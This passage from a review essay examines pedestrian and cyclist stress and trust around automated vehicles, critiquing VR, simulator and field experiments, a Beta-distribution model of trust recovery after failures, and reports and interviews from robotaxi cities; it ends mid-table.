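A further problem is that skin conductance responds late. In *Stressful urban walks* (Aghanejad, Birenboim and colleagues, 2026), people walked on a treadmill through a virtual street until a fire engine sounded its siren behind them. Their pupils began to widen immediately, but their skin conductance started to rise about 3 seconds after the siren began and peaked after about 10. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in 2.9 seconds, so if it alarms a pedestrian from that distance, her skin conductance may start to rise only as the car reaches her.

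The same participants also spent three minutes in a virtual park and three in a busy virtual street. They rated the street much more stressful, at an average of 2.3 compared with 0.3 for the park. However, average skin conductance was similar in both places, as was average heart rate, at 85 beats per minute in the street and 84 in the park. Reported stress did not correlate significantly with any of the bodily measures. Heart rate fluctuated more in the street, but pupils were larger in the park, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that people found the park pleasantly stimulating.

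Sensors gave more encouraging results in an outdoor experiment. *Assessing Pedestrian Stress with Biometric Sensing and Survey Responses* (Ma, 2025) reports on 30 people who walked a 1.2-mile (1.9-kilometre) route along six different kinds of street. They wore heart and skin sensors and eye-tracking glasses, and afterwards rated how stressful each street was. The researchers compared these ratings with 48 measures from the sensors.

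The two could agree, but mostly when the researchers compared each person's readings with their own readings elsewhere and allowed for other influences. Some people sweat more than others whatever they feel. Skin conductance responded faster to sudden stress, while heart rate variability and gaze were more reliable over periods of 30 to 120 seconds. Skin conductance is therefore better for measuring the response to a robotaxi that brakes without warning, provided that the researchers know exactly when it braked.

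To explain why sensors and surveys sometimes disagreed, Ma uses risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk near a level they accept. For example, someone who considers a street dangerous may slow down and look around more, and so stay fairly calm. The sensors would then record little stress, even if the person sincerely rated the street poorly. Participants also rated whole streets after the walk, so their ratings could not show how they felt at a particular moment.

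### Crossing a virtual street in Toronto

The largest of these experiments had 171 participants. For *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring*, Nazemi, Rababah and colleagues (2024) built a virtual copy of a street in central Toronto and measured skin conductance while people in headsets walked across it. The street had one lane in each direction and no signals. Participants went through each of 12 scenes twice and had up to a minute each time to find a gap and cross. If a car was about to hit them, the screen went black and they saw a message saying they had had an accident.

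The vehicles were ordinary cars, automated taxis with a roof sign, or automated vehicles with external displays showing pedestrians whether to stop or go. The scenes also varied in traffic, weather, time of day and the behaviour of a virtual pedestrian, and some had a median strip to wait on.

Each skin response is scaled so that 50 is that person's own average and 10 points is one standard deviation. The table shows the main differences from three separate statistical models. "Clear" means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

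| Comparison | Difference in points | Clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated taxis with roof sign, against ordinary cars | +0.7 | No |
| Automated vehicles with display, against ordinary cars | −0.8 | No |
| Dense, slow traffic, against lighter, faster traffic | +0.9 | No |
| Median strip, against none | −1.2 | No |
| Snow, against clear weather | −2.8 | Yes |
| Men, against women | −0.3 | No |
| Ages 55 to 65, against 18 to 24 | +7.4 | Yes |
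| Virtual pedestrian running across, against none | +2.9 | Yes |
| Waiting at the kerb, against walking on the pavement | +0.9 | Yes |
| In the first lane, against walking on the pavement | +7.5 | Yes |
| In the second lane, against walking on the pavement | +9.3 | Yes |

Being in the road mattered far more than the type of approaching vehicle. Based on the published figures, the average effect of either type of automated vehicle was probably no more than about 3 points in either direction. This is fairly good evidence against a large average effect, although failed sensors and missing answers left only 76 people in that part of the analysis.

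The average effect of vehicle type was near zero, but the effect varied between participants, with a standard deviation of about 4 points for the taxis and 4.5 for the vehicles with displays. (The published table labels these figures as t-values, but each is the square root of the variance printed next to it.) Some participants may therefore have found automated vehicles more arousing than ordinary cars, and others less.

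Nazemi and colleagues write that the median strip significantly reduced stress, but its t-value of −1.38 is well short of the usual threshold of about 2. The traffic comparison provides little evidence about the effect of traffic, because the average gap between cars was similar in the two conditions, at 3.0 and 3.2 seconds. Each lane was 3 metres wide without the median, so someone walking at 1 metre per second had barely enough time to cross it in an average gap in either condition. The age difference can only mean that older participants' responses in these scenes were higher relative to their other responses. It does not show that older people were more aroused overall, because scoring everyone against their own average removes differences in overall level.

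To find out what had caused each response, analysts watched recordings of what participants saw, listened to their comments and labelled each response as, for example, hesitation, crossing or fear of an accident. In the published model, responses attributed to fear of an accident averaged 14.9 points higher than those attributed to crossing, and those attributed to hesitation averaged 4.2 points lower than crossing. The article's text gives a larger figure for fear, about 22 points. The analysts could see the skin conductance trace in the corner of the recordings, so a big spike may have made them more inclined to look for something frightening.

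Hesitation, the label closest to uncertainty about a vehicle, was associated with less arousal than crossing. Someone hesitating at the kerb can still stay there, but once in the road they are exposed and have fewer options. The higher arousal during crossing therefore fits the idea that threat and loss of control add to the effect of uncertainty. However, the experiment cannot separate their effects from the effort of hurrying across, and some of the arousal in the second lane may have been a delayed response to stepping into the first.

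The experiment tested whether people react to the sight of automated vehicles in a stream of traffic, and on average they hardly reacted. It did not test how people react to strange driving, because the automated vehicles did not brake for no reason, stop and wait, or start one action and then switch to another.

### The missing acknowledgement from a driver

In Gothenburg, by contrast, people reported feeling clearly less safe with a car that seemed automated. Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, used a right-hand-drive Volvo with a dummy steering wheel on the left. The person behind the dummy wheel looked at pedestrians to suggest manual driving and read a newspaper to suggest that the car was driving itself. All the participants believed this deception.

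The first experiment had nine participants, who stood by the road, imagined a zebra crossing and said whether they would cross before the car stopped. They met the automated car with and without a strip of lights that showed what it was about to do, and rated their feelings after the encounters by choosing from sets of drawn figures. On average, they found the encounter less pleasant and slightly more activating without the lights, and felt less in control. One participant said of the car without lights, "It is like I am losing all control."

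Nine people are too few to establish much, and some found the control scale hard to understand. The study also had no ordinary car for comparison, so these ratings show the effect of removing lights that the researchers had just explained, not the effect of removing a driver.

The second experiment did include an ordinary car. Twenty-four people walked out from behind a wall in a parking garage, crossed the car's path to a parking meter and walked back. The car either approached at about 12 km/h and stopped about 3 metres from the corner, was already standing there, or drove past before they reached the roadway. After each encounter, participants rated how safe they had felt from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The table gives the median ratings for encounters where people crossed in front of the car.

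| Car | Approaching, then stopping | Already standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently driven by an attentive person | 5 | 5 |
| Apparently automated, no lights | 3 | 4 |
| Apparently automated, with lights | 5 | 5 |

People felt less safe without an attentive driver only when they had to walk in front of the car and rely on it to remain stopped. When the car drove past before they reached the roadway, their safety ratings did not differ significantly.

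Their comments suggest why. One participant, who had waited for the car to stop completely, said, "I did not know if it has noticed me at all." Another could not tell whether the stationary car was about to pull away, even after looking at the person behind the wheel. These participants missed getting a sign that someone had seen them and would take them into account. Several said they had not realised how much they relied on such signs.

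The drop from 5 to 3 is large, but the exact significance levels are unreliable because Habibovic and colleagues used a test designed for separate groups, although the same 24 people rated every kind of encounter. Participants also knew by then that the study was about automated driving and signals, and may have guessed which encounters the researchers expected to feel unsafe. The study compared a driver seeking eye contact with a person reading a newspaper in the driver's seat. Some of the unease may have come from seeing that person ignore the road, which would not happen with an empty seat.

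### The Dutch null result

In an experiment in Delft, pedestrians showed no measurable difference in stress when the driver of an approaching car was reading a newspaper rather than paying attention. For *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018) had 24 students stand beside a closed road while a car approached 20 times. The person in the passenger seat could drive it with a joystick. The car had an attentive driver, a driver reading a newspaper, or an inattentive driver together with a "self-driving" sign on the roof or on the bonnet and door. It stopped in half of the encounters and drove past in the other half.

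Participants stepped forward when they would start to cross and stepped back at the last moment they would still cross. Their critical gap was the time left at that last moment before the car reached them. After each encounter, they rated their stress from 0 to 10. *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, 2017), the thesis behind the article, describes the ratings as very low for every version of the car, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

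Average critical gaps ranged from 5.7 to 6.4 seconds, again with no significant difference. The shortest was for the ordinary car driven normally, which was also travelling slightly faster. The seemingly automated cars, which were driven by joystick, had gaps of 6.1 to 6.4 seconds, and the ordinary car had a gap of 6.2 seconds when it was also driven by joystick.

Yet many participants said the car's appearance had affected them. Of the 20 who noticed the signs, 14 said the signs had influenced their decision. Seven reported feeling more doubtful, less safe or more careful, while three felt safer because they assumed the car would stop. Of the 20 who noticed the newspaper, 19 said it had influenced them, mostly towards caution. Participants may have overestimated the effect of the car's appearance in hindsight, or the experiment may have been too small or too undemanding to detect it.

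Some evidence supports the second explanation. Participants were not allowed onto the road, so they were in no danger, and they rated the set-up's realism 6.4 out of 10 on average. Of the 20 people who answered a question about how the car was driven, only 9 thought it had ever driven itself, and another 9 thought a human had driven it every time. Rodríguez Palmeiro tried a skin conductance sensor in the pilot studies but dropped it as impractical, so the stress result is based entirely on what participants reported.

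Participants could also manage their stress by stepping back early. With the newspaper and no sign, those who stepped back while the car was further away tended to report less stress (a correlation of −0.52). The thesis reports dozens of correlations, so this one could be due to chance, but it is consistent with people using distance to stay calm.

### A missing driver and a strange manoeuvre

The Swedish and Dutch results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments put people in different situations. In Delft, the pedestrian saw the car coming along a straight road and could stay out of its way by standing still. In the garage, the pedestrian came out from behind a wall close to the car and had to walk in front of it. At a normal walking pace, she would have reached the roadway when the car was about 13 metres away and had not yet begun to brake. A driver's glance could have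 told her at that point whether the car would stop, but its motion could not.

The Gothenburg participants also knew that the car was sometimes automated, while many in Delft did not believe it. The Gothenburg group rated how safe they felt, which is not quite the same as stress. A person can judge a situation somewhat unsafe without being tense, especially when she knows that researchers arranged it.

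A missing driver seems to matter most at close range, when the car's motion doesn't show what it will do next and the pedestrian has to trust it. Human drivers also give explicit cues most often in these situations. Seeing a driver helps pedestrians little when the car's distance and speed already show whether it is safe to cross.

None of these experiments shows what happens when an automated vehicle behaves unexpectedly. In Toronto, Gothenburg and Delft, the researchers deliberately made the seemingly automated vehicles move in much the same way as the ordinary ones, to isolate the effect of the vehicle's appearance or its missing driver. In the public experiment by Rothenbücher and colleagues, only unexpected driving changed how people crossed. This suggests that strange motion disturbs people more than a missing driver does, although it is evidence about behaviour, not stress.

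A missing driver removes a source of reassurance that a pedestrian may not need. An unexplained stop or lurch, however, contradicts a prediction she has already made, possibly after she has stepped into the road, and it can affect people who never noticed that the driver was missing. The low stress ratings in Delft are therefore not evidence that phantom braking is harmless to a cyclist behind the vehicle.

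An experiment to separate the effects of erratic driving and driver absence would need to test ordinary and erratic driving, each with and without a visible driver, and record skin conductance and reported feelings in every encounter. If the erratic car caused as much stress with a driver as without one, the motion would explain the stress. If people tolerated the same lurch from a human but not from software, their beliefs about its cause would matter too.

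### Whether the stress lasts

The first Gothenburg experiment took about 40 minutes and the second about 20. Neither these experiments nor those in Toronto and Delft followed up with participants afterwards, so they cannot show whether anyone later avoided a route, gave up cycling or became persistently anxious. Habibovic and colleagues say it is unknown how encounters with automated vehicles develop over time, and people in the laboratory often grow calmer as sessions go on.

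Franssen and colleagues cite an experiment outside traffic in which uncertainty made unpleasant events worse, and they suggest that repeated exposure may make uncertainty itself unpleasant. In a survey during the pandemic, people who felt more uncertain also had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but those with social support and resilience were less affected. The survey could not establish whether the uncertainty or the symptoms came first. A few seconds of doubt at a crosswalk, even if they recur every morning, are also a much weaker stressor than a pandemic that threatened people's health and livelihoods for months.

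Unpredictable automated vehicles probably distress some people more than others. People with more intolerance of uncertainty, a personality trait, tend to expect bad outcomes when they don't know what will happen. Residents of cities with robotaxis describe fear and frustration, but a description of one bad encounter does not establish a lasting effect. To test for one, researchers could measure residents' intolerance of uncertainty before a robotaxi service opens in their city, ask the same people about their routes and anxiety over the following year, and compare them with residents of a similar city without the service.

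## How failures change trust

A brief, frightening encounter can change what a person expects of the next car. A pedestrian who was sure a robotaxi would stop, but saw it drive on, may wait longer next time, avoid the crossing, or dismiss the failure as a fluke.

### Trust in a vehicle that someone else chose

Trust is an attitude, which is distinct from the act of stepping into the road. Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, use a standard definition by Lee and See, under which a person trusts an agent if she expects it to help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she could come to harm. According to Motamedi and colleagues, a pedestrian whose goal is to cross the road has to expect the vehicle to detect her, understand that she wants to cross, stop, and stay stopped until she has reached the other side.

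Much of the research on trust in automation concerns operators, who can switch a machine off when they stop trusting it. A pedestrian did not choose the robotaxi and cannot switch it off, so if she distrusts it, she can only wait, step back or walk another way.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches a vehicle's real reliability. Suppose a robotaxi yields to 95 of every 100 people who wait at a certain crossing. A pedestrian's trust is well calibrated if she expects the robotaxi to yield about that often. She overtrusts it if she never doubts that it will yield, and distrusts it if she expects it to yield only half the time. *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) adds that people can overtrust a machine by underestimating either how likely it is to fail or how bad the consequences would be. *Wait or cross?* hypothesizes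 that overtrust in automated trucks lowers pedestrians' sense of risk.

People can trust some attributes of a vehicle and not others. *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles* (Parkin, Crawford and colleagues, 2022) cites a literature review by Hakimi and colleagues that found seven attributes related to trust: human safety, cyber security, data privacy, reliability, operational performance, satisfaction and experience, and economic value. Someone at the kerb can see how a car drives, but not how it handles their data.

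People may not clearly separate a vehicle's predictability from its competence or reliability. Jayaraman and colleagues used a questionnaire covering competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility, reliability and faith, and participants' answers on the six largely rose and fell together. A pedestrian who finds a car hard to predict will therefore probably also rate it as less competent.

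Parkin and colleagues tested how an automated vehicle's manoeuvres affect trust. On a university campus in Bristol, the vehicle turned into a side road, overtook a parked car and drove over a zebra crossing. Sometimes it had to yield to an actor on foot or on a bicycle, and sometimes the way was clear. The 134 participants also watched the same manoeuvres in a simulator. They trusted the vehicle more when it had to give way to a cyclist, and Parkin and colleagues think its behaviour reassured them. People who see a vehicle drive over an empty crossing do not learn how it would behave if someone were crossing. Trust did not differ significantly between pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, although the drivers watched the road trials from inside the vehicle.

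### Driving style and traffic lights in Michigan

A car can also lose trust without failing. In the experiment by Jayaraman and colleagues at the University of Michigan, 30 people, 28 of them students, wore headsets and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They had to carry three balls, one at a time, across a two-lane street. The task was meant to disguise the researchers' interest in how they crossed. Cars with nobody inside approached at 56 km/h and drove in one of three styles:

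| Driving style | Distance at which the car reacts | If the pedestrian is waiting at the kerb | If she is in the car's lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 50 m | Slows to 14 km/h | Stops 3 m away |
| Normal | 30 m | Slows to 25 km/h | Stops 2 m away |
| Aggressive | 10 m | Keeps its speed | Stops 1 m away |

Every car stopped for a pedestrian in its lane, but participants did not know it would. A real car driven in the aggressive style could not always have stopped in time. To stop from 56 km/h within 9 metres, it would have to brake at about 13.5 m/s², harder than ordinary tyres allow.

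Each participant encountered all three driving styles at a crossing without signals and at one where they could press a button to stop the traffic. After each of the six combinations, they rated their trust and the cars' aggressiveness from 1 to 7. They trusted the cars less when they thought the driving was aggressive, and more when there was a signal. The signal also weakened the link between aggression and trust. The strength of these effects is unclear because the article gives a coefficient for aggression of −0.17 in its text and −1.08 in its table.

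Jayaraman and colleagues explain the signal's effect as a reduction in uncertainty. A red light gives pedestrians a reason to expect the car to stop, especially if they believe that automated vehicles obey the law, so how the car approaches matters less. This fits the higher trust at traffic lights in the Munich experiment by Ilic and colleagues, but the Michigan study did not test the explanation. Another possibility is that participants who waited for the light had fewer close encounters with the aggressive cars, which stopped for the red light whether or not anyone was in the road.

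Another difficulty is that the analysis used participants' own ratings of aggression. Trust correlated at −0.47 with those ratings, but at only −0.08 with the driving style the researchers had set. People may differ in what they consider aggressive, or those who already distrusted the cars may have been more inclined to call them aggressive.

Participants who trusted the cars more let them come closer, spent more time crossing when the cars had right of way, and generally looked at approaching cars less while crossing. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they also waited longer before crossing, possibly because they felt less hurried. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that a car could estimate a pedestrian's trust from such behaviour and drive more aggressively if she seemed to trust it too much. Driving this way might lower her trust, but it would do so by making the car harder to predict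 while she was close to it.

### The light that failed twice in Leeds

The most thorough experiment on failure is *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020), which tested 60 people aged 18 to 35. Each completed 50 trials in a projection simulator at the University of Leeds, where an automated car came round a corner at 48 km/h. The car yielded in two thirds of the ordinary trials and drove past in the rest. A bright band of white light pulsed around the car in three quarters of the trials in which it yielded. The consent form stated that the light meant the car was yielding, and that without the light it might or might not yield.

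For half of the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half one second after. After every trial, participants rated from 1 to 10 how risky the situation was, how well they understood the vehicle and how much they trusted it.

In the first 36 trials, the light came on 18 times and the car yielded every time. In trial 37 the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 48 km/h. Twelve ordinary trials followed, and the same failure happened in trial 50.

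At that speed, the car covered the 38 metres in about 2.8 seconds. Crossing the 4.2-metre-wide road at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second takes 3 seconds. Even someone who set off from the edge the moment the light came on would still have been on the road when the car arrived.

The main analysis covers 53 people. Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven others who had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that were not yielding, sometimes straight into them, because nobody would do that in real traffic. The results were generally the same when these seven were included.

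At the first failure, 19 of the 53 (36%, though the article's abstract gives 35%) were on the road as the car passed. Some were more than a metre into the road, and the virtual car hit them. Others stepped out but retreated in time. Only four of the 53 had been on the road when a car passed in the earlier trials, so most of the 19 probably stepped out because of the light.

Mean risk ratings for the two failures ranged from 7.8 to 8.9, and mean trust ratings from 1.6 to 2.4. People lost trust even when they were out of the car's path. Those who stayed off the road at the first failure gave a mean trust rating of at most about 3.2, which is what it would be if everyone on the road had given the lowest possible rating.

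The ratings recovered on the next trial, when the light worked again. To see whether any drop remained, Kaleefathullah and colleagues compared the 12-trial block before the first failure with the block after it, using only trials in which the light came on. The table gives p-values, and the usual significance threshold is 0.05.

| | Light before braking (28 people) | Light after braking (25 people) |
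|---|---|---|
| On the road at the first failure | 10 | 9 |
| On the road at the second failure | 0 | 5 |
| Trust after the first failure | Lower (p < 0.001) | No clear change (p = 0.057) |
| Perceived risk after the first failure | Higher (p = 0.004) | No clear change (p = 0.22) |
| Moment of stepping out after the first failure | Later (p < 0.001) | Later (p = 0.004) |

The group whose light came on before braking had a measurable loss of trust that lasted for a dozen trials within an hour-long session. The other group's change in trust narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance, and the article does not test whether the two groups changed by different amounts.

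During the second failure, nobody who was used to an early light was on the road when the car passed, although the researchers had predicted that this group would be more likely to follow the light into the road. The researchers suggest that these participants had learned from the first failure to check that the car was slowing down, and that the early light gave them enough time to do so. Participants who got the light late may have felt that they had no time to check it and still benefit from it. If this is right, the drop in trust was useful, because people relied less on a signal that could be wrong.

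Kaleefathullah and colleagues call stepping out "misuse" of the light, which is rather harsh, since they had told participants what the light meant and it had been right all 18 times. Still, 18 successes are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a light that failed one time in seven would have about a 6% chance of working 18 times in a row. Real failures may be much rarer than that, so pedestrians cannot learn how common they are from a few crossings.

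The failure can happen even when the light works. A car might correctly signal that it will stop for a pedestrian further down the road, and someone nearer might think the signal is meant for her. The simulator was silent, whereas on a real street she might also hear that the car was not slowing. But she would have other vehicles to watch and would not have been trained to understand the light.

### Other display failures

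Holländer and colleagues found an even quicker recovery in a smaller experiment. Eighteen people wearing headsets walked along a pavement until a waste container blocked it and they had to step into the road. An automated car approached at 30 km/h with a display on its front. A green walking figure meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would keep going. Nine participants saw a correct display in all 12 trials. For the other nine, the display was wrong once, in the ninth trial, when the car either stopped while showing the hand or drove on while showing the walking figure.

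Ratings of safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car all dropped sharply in that trial and recovered in the next. The drop in confidence in the car suggests that people blamed the whole vehicle for a faulty display. At the end, seven of the nine participants still said that the car had behaved as they expected. They may have been judging the whole session, or they may have dismissed the failure as a fluke.

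None of the nine crossed during the failure, even when the car had stopped. This does not necessarily contradict the Leeds result, because only four or five of them can have seen the dangerous combination of a walking figure and a car that drove on. If each had a 36% chance of stepping out, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that none of them did. Participants also took 13 seconds on average to decide to cross, so many of them had probably been waiting for the car to stop anyway.

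The evidence for the drop and recovery is the average ratings for each trial, from nine people. The article's statistical test does not establish the drop, because it compares all the ratings from the two groups, and the group that experienced the failure gave higher ratings overall, for example 4.3 out of 5 for safety compared with 3.9.

Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, studied repeated failures with 19 people aged 18 to 40 and 17 aged 65 or over. Participants watched videos of a car driving through a car park at 15 km/h and imagined they wanted to walk across an empty parking space. A steady light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would let them cross.

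Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.75 after an introduction to the lights and rose to 5.32 after 18 trials in which they worked. It fell to 4.04 after another 18 trials, six of which contained a malfunction. The feeling of safety fell from 5.69 to 4.22. Participants also said they paid slightly more attention to the lights, so they had not started ignoring them.

Older participants trusted the display more overall than younger ones (5.17 compared with 4.29), and their ratings of its usefulness and their satisfaction with it fell less after the malfunctions. Hensch and colleagues see a tendency to overrely on the display, which would be worrying because older pedestrians are slower to get out of the way. However, the drop in trust itself did not differ significantly between the age groups. Participants also rated the display only once after the whole block, so older people may have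 found it harder to remember how often it had failed.

The experiment ended there, so it cannot show whether trust would have recovered. Hensch and colleagues cite a study by Faas and colleagues in which a single malfunction lowered trust only temporarily. One failure among many correct signals is easy to dismiss, but six in 18 trials suggest that the display is unreliable, so a slower recovery would be reasonable.

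### Why one failure can outweigh many successes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe how trust might change with each success or failure. They represent a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a spread of probabilities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Here α represents the weight of good experience and β the weight of bad experience, including whatever the person believed at the start. The model predicts that

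trust = α/(α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight, usually a larger one, to β.

Suppose a pedestrian starts with α = 8 and β = 2, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 5 to β (all invented numbers). Her trust is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80. If a robotaxi then fails to yield when she expected it to, her trust falls to 8/(8 + 7) ≈ 0.53. After 20 successes, it returns to 28/(28 + 7) = 0.80.

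The heavier weight is only part of the reason. If a failure also had a weight of 1, trust would fall from 0.80 to 8/11, or 0.73, while a success would raise it only to 9/11, or 0.82. The failure would still change trust four times as much, because someone who already expects success learns little from another one. To restore the original level, α has to grow in the same proportion as β, so the number of successes needed is

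(weight of a failure / weight of a success) × α/β

In the example, that is 5 × 4 = 20 successes. Restoring trust after a single failure takes more successes when the person initially trusted the vehicle more. A pedestrian who started with a trust of 0.95 has an α/β of 19, so she would need 5 × 19 = 95.

After long experience, a failure reduces trust less, but recovery takes just as many successes. With α = 80 and β = 20, trust again starts at 0.80 and one failure lowers it only to 0.76, but regaining 0.80 still takes 20 successes.

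The model also has an awkward consequence for calibration. If a vehicle succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

r × weight of a success / [r × weight of a success + (1 − r) × weight of a failure]

With the invented weights, someone who repeatedly meets a 90% reliable vehicle ends up with a trust of 0.64. If trust should equal reliability, they will always trust the vehicle too little, however much experience they have. That may be sensible caution, since a failure at a crossing can kill them and a success saves them a few seconds.

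Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. When updated with occasional trust reports, the model predicted trust on a scale from 0 to 1 with a typical error of 0.07, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. For most people, failures did have a larger weight than successes. But some participants' trust fluctuated in ways the model could not predict, and four almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did.

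The example's 5 to 1 ratio is probably too high for some tasks. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) fitted a related model to people working with a robot that moved tiles and found weights of 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure. With those weights, the pedestrian who started at 0.80 would need only about five successes to recover.

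Nobody appears to have tested Guo and Yang's model on pedestrians, and the Leeds ratings do not fit it well. In the example, one success after the failure would raise trust only from 0.53 to 0.56, but the Leeds participants' ratings jumped back at once. The model's gradual recovery is closer to what *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) found when it measured people's trust in imperfect automation at a series of intersections. Their trust dropped drastically when they found that the automation could fail, then rebuilt more slowly than it had first grown.

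The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. The Leeds participants rated "the behavior and appearance of the automated vehicle" immediately after each trial, so they may have been judging only the car they had just seen, giving a low rating to one that failed and a high rating to the next one, which worked. The smaller drop in ratings that remained over the following block, and how long participants then waited before stepping out, might better reflect what they had learned about such cars in general.

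The model would be even harder to apply to a street, because it assumes that each encounter is plainly a success or a failure and that the vehicle's reliability never changes. But a robotaxi may yield and then lurch forward while a pedestrian is crossing, and a software update can make her past experience out of date. The model also gives every failure the same weight, although being hit should surely count for more than being kept waiting.

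### Wrong signals and wrong movements

In the failure trials of the Leeds experiment, the light was wrong, but the car moved exactly as it did whenever it was not going to yield. A participant who ignored the light and waited for the car to slow down would have been safe, which is why Kaleefathullah and colleagues want pedestrians to learn what such lights can and cannot indicate. In the study by Holländer and colleagues, the walking figure and yellow hand were also wrong while the car moved normally.

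People can learn to disregard a faulty display and watch how the car moves, but they have no such check when the movement itself is misleading. If a robotaxi slows to a stop and then pulls away as a pedestrian steps out, she was already relying on the cue that people are supposed to trust over a display. Phantom braking puts a cyclist behind the car in the same position. After failures like these, pedestrians and cyclists can only keep more distance or wait longer.

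In three of the six malfunctions in the car-park experiment, the steady light stayed on but the car turned into the space the participant wanted to cross. In the other three, the sweeping light signalled that the participant could cross, but the car drove straight on, posing no danger. Hensch and colleagues suspect that the dangerous turns caused most of the fall in trust, but participants rated the display only after seeing both kinds of malfunction, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

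Most experiments on failure have therefore tested displays that few pedestrians have seen. They do not show how much trust people lose when a driverless car with no display brakes, creeps or sets off unexpectedly, or whether that trust would recover as quickly. An experiment could test this using the Leeds procedure without the light. After a series of normal stops, the car would begin to yield and then accelerate. Ratings after each trial would measure the immediate reaction, and a session some weeks later could show whether people still waited longer before crossing.

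## What people report from streets with driverless vehicles

The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a self-driving car that seemed to yield on a real street and then pulled away. The scene appears in its account of "The Halting Problem", a study in which Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from the back seats of self-driving cars.

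In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, wanting to cross where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows. The two adults wave it on, but it stops right beside them for 11 seconds. The family starts to walk, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger in the back opens a window and shouts an apology, explaining that it is a self-driving car.

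### What went wrong at the kerb

Brown (2024) explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that road users combine movements to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency. When a human driver slows beside people who want to cross, they usually take it as an offer to go first. The adults waved to decline this offer and let the vehicle go first instead. A human driver would probably have driven on, or stopped and waved back.

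The family had good reason to think that the car would let them cross. It stopped, as a driver would when insisting that they go first. The longer it waited, the more convincing that interpretation became, because few drivers who meant to go first would wait so long. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the family could have covered about 15 metres in those 11 seconds, enough to cross most residential streets.

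The video can't show why the software acted as it did, but the sequence suggests an explanation. The software may have slowed the car in case the people at the kerb stepped out, without any plan to let them go first. If it couldn't interpret the wave, the car would have stopped because the family was still there. The longer the family stood still, the less likely the software may have rated them to cross. The car then set off at about the moment when the family decided, from its waiting, that it was safe to walk. Other explanations are possible, for example that the software recognised the wave but responded far too late.

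The family in this clip got out of the way, and the university mentions no contact in its account, so Brown's claim that the car "ends up driving into them anyway" is too strong.

### Cars that halt

In The Conversation's *Driverless cars*, Brown reports that the cars in the team's recordings most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping in the road, sometimes in very ordinary circumstances. The recordings can't show how often this happens per mile, because the researchers examined episodes closely instead of counting them across a fleet, and people are more likely to upload an odd moment than an uneventful ride. The videos also predate much of the software now on the road. Brown was still working on the underlying problem in early 2026, when Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) described his project on how drivers show their intentions by going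 slowly or quickly, and why computers struggle with this.

Some cars stop because they are waiting for remote guidance, which Waymo trains its cars to request when they come to a traffic light that isn't working. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas said that when a whole section of San Francisco lost power, these requests quickly overwhelmed the remote operators. A pedestrian beside one of those cars could not have known that it was waiting for an answer, or that it might move as soon as one arrived.

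According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's expansion to 15 US cities keeps bringing its cars into situations they are not programmed to handle. Sometimes the result is only a delay. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* quotes a motorist ("Who can I yell at") who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection and finally called the police.

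### Fifty-two interviews in robotaxi cities

Videos seldom show what people thought. The fullest source on this is *It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025), which reports 52 interviews with residents of US cities where driverless vehicles operate. Unlike most participants in experiments, these people met the vehicles in everyday life. Of the 34 who said how often they met them as pedestrians, 26 said at least once a week.

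The researchers found seven participants through a Reddit forum about self-driving cars and two more through those seven. Forum members may know more about the technology than their neighbours, and they probably view it more favourably. A recruitment agency supplied the other participants, and a screening question excluded anyone who never encountered the vehicles as a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or driver. Participants received $25 to $80. Of those who stated their education, 82% had a university degree.

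Many participants also drove, and some were regular robotaxi passengers. Fewer had encountered automated vehicles while cycling than while walking. Only 14 people said they encountered them at least weekly while cycling, and 10 said they never did. Nordhoff and colleagues did not compare the groups, so a count of people who felt frustrated may include both cyclists whom a car edged towards and drivers stuck behind a slow one.

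The interviews took place online and lasted about 45 minutes. The team sorted the answers into themes by hand, then used the language model GPT-3.5 to look for themes they had missed. They counted each participant once per theme, however often that person mentioned it.

| What participants mentioned | Number of the 52 |
|---|---|
| The vehicle getting stuck or blocking traffic | 27 |
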